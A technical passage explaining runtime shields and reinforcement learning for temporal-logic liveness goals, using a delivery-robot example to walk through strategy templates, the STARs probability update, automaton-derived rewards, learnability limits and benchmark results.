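On other maps, a template can leave out some winning strategies. In an example adapted from Anand and colleagues, turn leads to a lift instead of Alcove, and the environment decides whether the lift takes the robot to Goal or back to Corridor. Suppose the robot always tries the lift first and advances only when the lift has just brought it back. It is sure to reach Goal whatever the lift does. But if the lift goes to Goal every time, the robot passes through Corridor again and again without ever advancing, which violates the live group for advance.

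The algorithm finds the live groups by searching backwards from Goal. It first adds the states from which the agent can reach Goal in one step, then the states one step further back, and so on. Each live group contains the actions that lead from one layer of states to the next layer closer to Goal. The template therefore keeps the distances that a shield for the region B computes and then discards. For GF Goal, the running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. For all the objectives in the paper, computing a template takes no longer in the worst case than computing a single strategy in the standard way.

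Co-live actions matter for a different kind of goal, such as retiring the robot to Alcove one day, which in LTL is F G Alcove. For this goal, the actions wait at Dock, back and advance are co-live. The robot can make a thousand more deliveries first, but it must eventually turn. The liveness-preserving shields for hardware could not handle goals of the form "eventually forever", but templates can, because the algorithm works for parity games and so for every omega-regular property.

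### Turning a template into a shield

*Follow the STARs*, by Anand and colleagues, adds the missing step of deciding when to act. STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields) apply to trained policies that assign a probability to every action, a kind that many learning algorithms produce. At each step, the shield adjusts these probabilities before the agent draws an action.

For each live group, the shield counts how often the agent has been in a source state since it last took an action from the group. For each co-live action, it counts how often the agent has taken it. The designers choose two numbers, an enforcement parameter γ and a threshold θ. The update then goes as follows:

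1. Set the probability of every unsafe action to 0.
2. Add γ times the group's count to every action in a live group.
3. Subtract γ times its own count from every co-live action.
4. Treat negative values as 0 and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. Set every probability of at most θ to 0, and rescale again.

Suppose the robot's policy at Dock is wait with probability 0.99 and go with probability 0.01, and the designers choose γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After c waits in a row, step 4 gives go the probability

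(0.01 + 0.1c)/(1 + 0.1c).

| Waits since the last go | Probability of go after the update |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.91 |
| 188 | 1 |

At a count of 188, the probability of wait has fallen to 0.05, so the threshold removes it and the robot must choose go. As a side effect, the threshold also removes go when the count is 0 (the first row), because its original probability of 0.01 is below θ. The robot therefore always waits at least once before a trip.

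The shield reduces the average number of times this robot waits before leaving from 99 to about four. With the shield, the chance that it ever waits 188 times in a row is smaller than 10⁻¹⁷⁰. In practice, the robot leaves because of the gradual increase. The threshold is there for the proof, where it strengthens the guarantee from "the robot leaves with probability 1" to "the robot leaves on every run".

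The enforcement parameter sets the pace. With the same policy and threshold, it has these effects:

| γ | Average number of waits | Count at which the robot must go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13 | 1,880 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 188 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 19 |

Designers can change γ while the agent is running. Anand and colleagues suggest raising it when the goal becomes urgent, for example when the agent has to reach a safe zone after an alarm.

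The update also breaks the loop that a badly chosen replacement action can cause. Suppose the robot's policy always picks push in Corridor. Removing push would leave no action with a positive probability, so the researchers first add a small amount, say 0.001, to every action's probability. Turn is also unsafe, so back and advance each get a probability of 1/2. If the robot goes back, the count for advance rises to 1, and advance has a probability of 0.99 on the next trip.

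### What the theorems promise, and under which conditions

Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded policy always follows its template, so it meets the specification if the agent starts in the winning region. If the engineers assume an opponent controls every chance event when they compute the template, every run meets the specification. If they treat those events as random, a run meets it with probability 1. The second approach covers a robot whose attempts to advance sometimes fail, for which there would be no winning states under the first.

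Neither version requires exact transition probabilities, but the engineers need the correct list of possible transitions. The original policy must also give every action a positive probability, which the small added amounts can ensure.

A policy that chooses each permitted action with at least some fixed probability would reach a reachable goal with probability 1 even without a shield. STARs also work when there is no such lower limit. The robot in the earlier example has a chance of leaving Dock that starts at 1/4 and halves at every step. Without the shield, it stays at Dock forever with a probability of about 0.58. With the shield, the growing count outweighs the shrinking probability, and the robot leaves.

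A second theorem shows that the shielded agent can stay close to the original one. For any length l and tolerance ε, there are values of γ and θ such that, for every l-step history from which the specification can still be satisfied, the shielded policy's probability of producing it is at most ε lower than the original policy's. For example, the original policy that chooses wait with probability 0.99 at each step has a 90.4% chance of waiting ten times in a row. Under the shield, that chance is only 2.7% with γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, but 90.0% with γ = 0.0001 and θ = 0.001.

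The designers can make the shielded robot resemble the original over any finite length, but they have to fix that length before they choose γ. For the robot with the shrinking probability, the original chance of l waits in a row never falls below 0.57, however large l is, but under any fixed γ the shielded chance approaches 0 as l grows.

The paper also measures interference as the average difference between the original and adjusted action probabilities over a whole run. If the template contains only live groups, suitable parameters can bring this average below any ε. This isn't guaranteed if the template includes unsafe or co-live actions, because if a policy keeps choosing the push action, even a gentle shield has to correct it every time.

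Two results about reward assume that every state belongs to the winning region. If the agent's return discounts later rewards, the shielded policy can come within any ε of the original return, because a small γ postpones the shield's influence until the remaining rewards add little to the return. If the return is the average reward over an endless run, postponing doesn't help, and the agent must be able to alternate forever between collecting rewards and visiting the goal. For objectives such as GF Goal, the result in the longer version of the paper by Anand and colleagues requires every state to be reachable from every other.

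For example, suppose that return leads from Goal to a second dock with its own corridor, and that the robot can never get back to the first dock, the only place where waiting earns a reward. The robot with the shrinking probability earns at least 0.57 per step on average, because it often stays at the first dock forever. With a shield, it always leaves eventually, so its average reward is 0 for every γ.

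Under a final theorem, designers can choose γ and θ so that every run visits the goal at or above a chosen frequency. This frequency can be as high as one visit every n steps, where n is the number of states. The theorem has the same conditions as the version of the average-reward result in which every run meets the specification. The robot's winning region has three states, so the theorem would allow for a delivery every three steps. That frequency is too high for a robot that prefers to wait. The shield adds nothing to the "go" action while the count is 0, so the robot can wait once before every trip, and some of its runs then deliver at most once every four steps.

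### Grids, kitchens and a lunar lander

The first experiments used a benchmark that Anand and colleagues call FactoryBot, in which a robot moves around a grid. They generated 383 square grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells and random walls. Some cells gave rewards, and the robot had to keep visiting others, which were marked green. The original policy maximized the average reward without regard to the green cells. Each test ran for 100,000 steps.

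As γ increased, the robot visited the green cells more often and its reward fell further below the optimum. Both effects depended on how far the rewards were from the green cells. They were close in 194 of the grids and far away in the other 189, where each visit took more time and the designers had to choose a smaller γ to keep a given share of the reward.

The researchers compared STARs with a simpler method that makes the original policy more random. In these grids, randomness alone brings the robot to the green cells infinitely often with probability 1, so both methods satisfy the specification in theory. But a more random robot wanders and reaches the green cells by accident. For a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited them far more often. Adding randomness never raised the frequency above a very low level, while STARs could raise it much further by accepting a lower reward.

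Neither method had to compete with a quantitative shield, because the tool by Avni and colleagues was not publicly available.

The second benchmark, Overcooked-AI, is a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook and serve soup together. The specification required them to keep producing soups that followed an additional recipe. The kitchens had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing the shield for the largest took about an hour. Engineers need to compute the shield only once, before the agents start work.

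The most striking results come from LunarLander, a standard test in which a spacecraft fires its thrusters to land safely. The researchers placed the landing pad at random and trained a policy to touch down gently anywhere. They compared the policy with and without shields in 200 runs. The safety shield was meant to stop the craft from leaving the area or landing beside the pad.

| Shield | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land there |
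|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety shield | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was meant to rule out the wrong landing places but did not guide the craft towards the right one, which is probably why successful landings took longest with it. STARs pushed the craft towards the pad. The averages in the last column cover very different numbers of landings on the pad, 21 for the unshielded craft and 174 for the craft with STARs.

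No theorem guarantees the 87% success rate. The simulated craft's state has eight continuous dimensions, including speed and tilt, but the shield's model was a 60 by 60 grid of positions in which each action moves the craft by exactly one cell. A real thruster doesn't do that, so the model breaks the condition that the list of transitions be correct. The craft would reach the pad on every run in the model, but it missed in 26 of 200 simulated runs.

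### New goals and closed doors

Templates consist of separate conditions, so engineers can combine them. If the owner adds a second delivery point while the robot is working, the engineers compute a template for the new goal alone and add its conditions to the old ones. The guarantees still hold as long as the robot is in the winning region for all the goals together when the new goal is added. If an action is temporarily unavailable, the shield leaves it out of the template until it is available again.

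Two templates can also conflict. Endless deliveries require advance to recur forever, but retiring to Alcove requires it to stop. When templates conflict at a state, the algorithm of Anand and colleagues adds a requirement that the agent eventually stay away from that state, then computes new templates. For these two goals, this leaves no solution, because the robot can't deliver without passing through Corridor. In less clear-cut cases, the algorithm can miss solutions that exist, though this never happened in the 2023 paper's 1,400 test cases. *Quantitative Strategy Templates* (2025) extends templates to numerical objectives, for which the algorithm failed in fewer than 10% of the test cases.

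Pushing the agent towards its goal is useless if the environment blocks the way. Suppose two delivery points are behind separate doors, and one door will never open again. No finite observation can prove this. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) propose a controller that estimates whether each door will keep opening. Before deployment, the engineers compute one strategy for each set of doors that might keep opening. At run time, a monitor for each door produces a number between 0 and 1, which approaches 1 if the door keeps opening and 0 if it doesn't. At each step, the controller picks a strategy at random, favouring those that fit the current estimates.

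Krishna and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the controller settles on the strategy that achieves the most goals. They assume that the set of doors that keep opening does not depend on the robot's strategy, as long as the robot never blocks a door for good. A door that shuts whenever the robot approaches would violate this assumption. They also assume that the time between openings has some limit, though nobody has to know it. In theory, the controller can take exponentially long to settle, but in the tests it took a few hundred steps. The number of strategies to prepare doubles with each additional door.

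### Is it still a shield?

Neither design interferes minimally, in the sense used for safety shields, when it pushes the agent towards its goal. For example, after the robot waits once at Dock, it can still deliver forever, but STARs already make another wait less likely. Both designs measure how much the shield changes, using either a penalty for each change or a distance between probabilities.

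STARs also impose a deadline, though the designers never state one. Suppose the policy prefers back over advance in Corridor as strongly as it prefers wait over go at Dock. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the robot can wait at most 188 times before each trip and turn back at most 188 times before each delivery, so at most 35,911 steps can pass between two deliveries. Unlike with an ordinary deadline, the pressure builds up gradually, so the robot almost never comes near the limit.

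A gradual push can still override a good reason for waiting. Suppose the robot's battery needs ten steps at Dock to charge, but the template's map doesn't include the battery. The policy chooses go with probability 0.01 while the battery charges and 0.99 afterwards. Without a shield, the robot leaves too early in about 10% of cases. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, it does so in 97%. With γ = 0.001 and θ = 0.001, it does so in 14%, but a robot that stalls for no reason then waits about 31 times before each trip instead of four. Waiting alone doesn't distinguish the two robots, so the designers have to decide which mistake they prefer, or include the battery in the model.

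Ehlers's description of a shield as a controller that enforces a specification fits STARs well. The live groups contain a complete route to the goal, and as the counts rise, the shield increasingly follows that route instead of the policy. In the grid tests, the original policy ignored the green cells, so only the shield deliberately moved the agent towards them. The lunar lander's policy had likewise learned nothing about the pad.

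But the shield could not have landed the craft by itself, because its grid did not include speed or tilt. It set the direction, and the trained policy made the touchdown gentle. This worked because the craft could change direction without losing its ability to land. Where the agent's route to the goal is harder to separate from its skill in following that route, the shield's push may disrupt what the agent has learned, as the shields with a low λ did when they lengthened the queues at the traffic lights.

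## Can the agent be trained on the liveness goal while the shield handles safety?

STARs get a stalled robot moving by adjusting its action probabilities at run time. Engineers can instead train the robot's own policy to make the deliveries. They assign the safety part of the owner's wish, G ¬Crash, to the shield and turn the liveness part, GF Goal, into a reward. They can derive this reward from an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal, rather than inventing it by hand. *Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) uses specifications that combine "always safe" with a goal, and adds a correction to each learned action to keep the robot safe.

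### From formula to reward

The automaton for GF Goal needs only one state. It reads the robot's trace step by step and marks each arrival at Goal as an accepting step. A trace satisfies the formula if it contains infinitely many accepting steps. The simplest reward is 1 for each accepting step and 0 for every other step. Waiting at Dock forever then has a return of 0, and delivering has a higher return, whatever the discount factor.

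Other goals require memory. Suppose there is a second delivery point, Annex, which the robot reaches from Corridor by the action side and leaves by returning to Dock. The owner wants GF Goal ∧ GF Annex. If the robot earned 1 for every visit to either place, it could collect the full reward without ever going to Annex. The automaton therefore has two states, "Goal next" and "Annex next". A visit to Goal moves it from the first to the second, and a visit to Annex moves it back, which is the only accepting step.

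The robot learns on the product of the map and this automaton, so Corridor becomes two states:

| State in the product | Best action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, Goal next | advance | 0 |
| Corridor, Annex next | side | 1 |

A robot that only visits Goal now gets no reward, while one that alternates gets a reward of 1 every six steps. Without the automaton's state, a deterministic policy would have to make the same choice in Corridor every time.

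For goals such as F G Alcove (retire to Alcove for good), no deterministic automaton of this kind exists. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) uses automata with a single free choice, which the agent can make through an extra action. In this example, the action commits the agent to staying in Alcove from then on. After it, every step in Alcove is accepting, and any step elsewhere rules out all further reward. These automata let the method cover every omega-regular property.

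### When the better score goes to the worse policy

Rewarding the agent for each accepting step has a flaw. Suppose the robot has a second way back from Goal, an action called hurry. It takes the robot straight to Corridor with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the robot skids into Alcove. The safety shield permits hurry because the robot doesn't crash in Alcove.

A robot that always returns by way of Dock delivers every three steps forever. A robot that always hurries delivers every two steps, but is certain to end up in Alcove, after 99 more deliveries on average. With a discount factor of g = 0.9, the future rewards from Goal are worth

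0.9² / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 2.99 for returning, and
0.99 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9²) ≈ 4.50 for hurrying.

The policy that satisfies GF Goal with probability 0 gets the higher score. Returning scores higher only if g is above 0.99, which is 1 minus the risk of skidding. If the risk were one in a million, g would have to exceed 0.999999. So the designers can't choose g correctly without knowing a probability that the robot is supposed to learn. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) adds that learning becomes slow and potentially unstable as the discount factor approaches 1.

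Maximizing the average reward per step would solve this case, because the hurrying robot's long-run average is 0. It fails when the agent takes its risk only once. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first always takes an accepting step once every ten steps. The second either takes only accepting steps or never takes one, each with probability 0.5. Their average rewards are 0.1 and 0.5, so maximizing the average favors the second policy, even though it satisfies the goal only half the time and the first always does.

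### Rewarding the chance of never stopping

Hahn and colleagues solve the problem by changing what the agent maximizes:

1. They add a new state to the product, a sink that the agent can't leave.
2. At each accepting step, the run moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it continues as before.
3. The agent maximizes the probability of reaching the sink, without discounting.

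An agent that takes infinitely many accepting steps reaches the sink with probability 1, because its chance of escaping it n times is ζⁿ. How often it takes them makes no difference. The returning robot therefore scores 1. The hurrying robot, about to arrive at Goal, scores

(1 − ζ) / (1 − 0.99ζ),

which is 0.92 for ζ = 0.9, 0.50 for ζ = 0.99 and 0.09 for ζ = 0.999. It scores below 1 for every ζ, so the designers can't choose a wrong value.

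This holds whenever some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. If none does, ζ must be close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that ζ is close enough if (1 − ζ)f is smaller than d. The number f is the largest expected number of accepting steps that any policy takes before it settles into its final routine, and d is the difference in success probability between the best policies and the next best. Both numbers depend on the unknown environment.

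Even where every ζ is correct in theory, the choice of ζ can matter in practice. In one test, the agent had to choose between two chains of states. One had accepting steps throughout but ended in a dead end, while the other had none until its end, where they continued forever. With a small ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally after 20,000 episodes, so the agent mixed them and succeeded with probability 0.5. As ζ approached 1, the probability of success jumped to 1. But a large ζ also makes rewards rare. At ζ = 0.9999, the delivery robot would reach the sink only once per 10,000 deliveries on average. Across 21 models with at most 122 states each, the learned success probabilities agreed with exact calculations.

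*Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2021) gets a similar effect by making the discount factor depend on the state. An accepting state gives a small reward r and has a discount factor of 1 − r, while all other states have 1 − r². When r is small, time spent between accepting states barely lowers the score. With r = 0.01, a robot about to arrive at Goal scores about 0.98 if it returns and 0.50 if it hurries.

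A shield can also remove the problem if it does more than prevent crashes. The shield for B, the region from which the robot can keep delivering, blocks hurry because the action might end in Alcove. Inside B, the simple reward of 1 per accepting step works with any discount factor. The robot can reach Goal from every state in B, so the best policy has a positive value in all of them. A routine without deliveries would have a value of 0, so the best policy cannot settle into one and keeps delivering with probability 1. The argument fails if the robot can also earn rewards for other things, or if the shield's model leaves out the risk of skidding.

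Blocking the way into Alcove also makes average rewards usable. Kazemi and colleagues prove that their average-reward method converges if the agent can get from every state to every other, or under a slightly weaker condition. In such an environment, the agent can recover from any mistake. The robot's full map doesn't qualify because of Alcove, but the map with only Dock, Corridor and Goal does. The method works for goals like GF Goal, where a run that meets the goal still meets it after any finite history is added to the start. The agent learns in one continuous run.

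### What a finite number of trials can establish

These convergence results describe what happens as training goes on forever. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked what an algorithm can guarantee after a finite number of trials. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the formula be within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities.

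The obstacle is easy to reproduce with a robot in a room with two buttons. Each time the robot presses one of them, a door to Goal opens with probability p and lets it through. Each time it presses the other, it falls into a trap with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which, and until it has observed one of the two events, it can only guess. To find the right button with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

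N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

trials. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 trials if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. For any fixed number of trials, there is a p small enough to make that number insufficient.

Yang and colleagues extend this argument to show that the only learnable LTL formulas are those with some fixed horizon H, meaning that the first H steps of any trace settle whether it satisfies the formula. "Make ten deliveries in the first 100 steps" is learnable, but GF Goal is not. Even the safety property "never fall into the trap" is not learnable, and neither is the rule that every delivery must follow the last one within ten steps. The result holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state, so better exploration would not help.

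Shields don't contradict this theorem, because engineers compute them from a model and not from trials alone. Extra knowledge also removes the obstacle for learning. Yang and colleagues cite one algorithm that needs a lower bound on the smallest nonzero transition probability, and another that needs to know how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. For example, if the designers know that no possible event has a probability below 0.01, then a button that can do something has a probability below 0.001 of showing no effect in 688 presses. After that many presses without an effect, they can largely ignore the possibility that the button does something.

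A correct list of possible transitions, which many shields require anyway, would settle the two-button case immediately. But if both buttons can lead to either outcome and differ only in the odds, the list isn't enough, and the robot again has to wait for rare events to find out which is better.

### Learning inside a permissive strategy

A designer can also enforce the liveness goal before learning starts and leave only the task reward to the agent. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, first compute a permissive strategy, one that allows several ways of satisfying the specification, and then let the agent learn which earns the most reward. Every policy the agent can try satisfies the specification, even at the start of training. Their algorithm treats the environment as an opponent and maximizes the reward the agent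 is guaranteed to get.

The result is optimal if a maximally permissive strategy exists and the engineers can compute it, because the shield then rules out no good policy. Wen and colleagues prove this for safety specifications that consist of an initial condition and rules about single steps. In their test, a robot on a 4×4 grid had to avoid another robot and earned a reward of 1 whenever the two were diagonal to each other. The values it learned matched the theoretical maximum from every starting position.

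With liveness goals, there may be no optimum to find. One of the paper's examples is a system that earns 10 for every step in its first state but must eventually leave it. One more step there always pays more, and staying forever violates the goal. The agent has to settle for the best policy inside whatever permissive strategy the engineers computed, and this can cost a lot. On a 3×3 grid, Wen and colleagues required the robot to visit one of two corners infinitely often. They compared a permissive strategy without memory with several that used a counter to limit the number of moves between visits:

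| Limit on the counter | Best discounted reward learned | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No counter, strategy without memory | 5.74 | 10 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

With a discount factor of 0.9, no policy can earn a discounted return above 10. The counters are deadlines, and a looser deadline gives the agent more freedom but also more states to learn about.

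### Combining the goal with a task reward

When the goal and the task are both given as rewards, the designers have to decide how much each counts. The simplest way is to add them with weights. Suppose waiting at Dock earns 1 per step because it saves energy, and each delivery earns w. At g = 0.9, the robot delivers only if w is above 3.01, so delivery still depends on a reward threshold, as it does with ordinary task rewards.

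Bozkurt and colleagues use a strict order of priority instead. Their algorithm first keeps only the actions that maximize the probability of staying safe. Among these, it keeps those that maximize the probability of satisfying the temporal goal, and only then considers the task reward. With a small probability, the agent picks randomly from the remaining actions, so that it doesn't collect reward forever without progressing toward the temporal goal.

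Putting safety first changed which route was better in their grid world. One route always led to the goal but broke a safety rule with probability 0.2. The other never broke the rule, but the agent got stuck on the way with probability 0.36. If safety and the goal are combined in one formula, the first route is better because it satisfies the formula with probability 0.8, against 0.64 for the second. When safety came first, the agent learned to take the second route in about 131,000 episodes. After reaching the rewarding cell, it earned about 85 of a possible 88 while still choosing 5% of its actions at random.

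Applied strictly, this order can also produce a stall. If every trip carried a one-in-a-billion risk of a crash, the safest policy would be to stay at Dock, and the delivery goal would never affect the choice. The algorithm tolerates small differences between actions, so in practice it might overlook such a risk. It also has to learn which actions are unsafe by trying them. Bozkurt and colleagues designed it for environments that the engineers know too little about to build a shield.

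### How often trained agents succeed

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines an automaton-based reward with a safety filter, but the filter is learned. The method extracts from the automaton what the robot must avoid at each stage and which subgoal comes next. One neural network estimates future reward, and another estimates the worst safety value ahead. The robot takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those the second network rates as safe.

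They trained three simulated robots for 5 million steps each, with five training runs per task. These are the success rates on the tasks with an obstacle:

| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, always avoid the obstacle | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Reach two goals, avoid the obstacle until the first | 60% | 97.5% | 87.5% |
| Visit two goals in a loop forever, always avoid the obstacle | 62.5% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

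Two earlier methods never scored above 15% on these tasks, and both scored 0% on the endless loop. An episode lasts only 1,000 steps, which is too short to show whether a robot would loop forever. Manganaris and colleagues therefore counted an episode as a success if the robot completed at least one full loop and never touched the obstacle, so a robot that stalled after its first loop would pass.

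Much of the performance came from treating a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the robot ended up. Without this technique, the average success rate on all tasks except the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. An automaton's reward is correct but rare, so most attempts early in training receive none.

*Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) measures endless tasks in a similar way, by counting how many accepting cycles an agent completes in 1,000 steps. It excludes one older method from these tests because that method rewrites the formula as the agent makes progress and gives a reward only when nothing remains to be done, which never happens for GF Goal.

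An agent that has to learn safety along with everything else tends to be less safe on long tasks. In *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained on temporal goals, agents trained with most methods broke safety rules much more often on endless tasks than on finite ones. The exception was the method from *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), whose violation rate rose only slightly. With this method, the agent pursues the automaton's subgoals one by one under an explicit safety constraint.

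*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) reverses this division of labour by giving the corrective controller the list of places to visit. The controller adds a correction to the agent's action while any places remain on the list, and the agent is trained only on the task reward.

### One policy or every policy

Manganaris and colleagues ran 80 test episodes for each figure in their table. If a robot completes all 80 episodes in a test of that size, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3.7% for episodes of the same length in the same environment. A skid with a probability of one in a million would probably not show up in such a test.

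A shield's guarantee, by contrast, doesn't depend on which policy the robot follows. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities lie within the model's ranges, every policy their shield admits is safe, and that it admits every safe policy. If the delivery robot runs behind the shield for B and its owner later retrains it with a bonus for saving energy, the proof that it can't crash or trap itself still applies. But its past deliveries are no evidence that the new policy will ever leave Dock.
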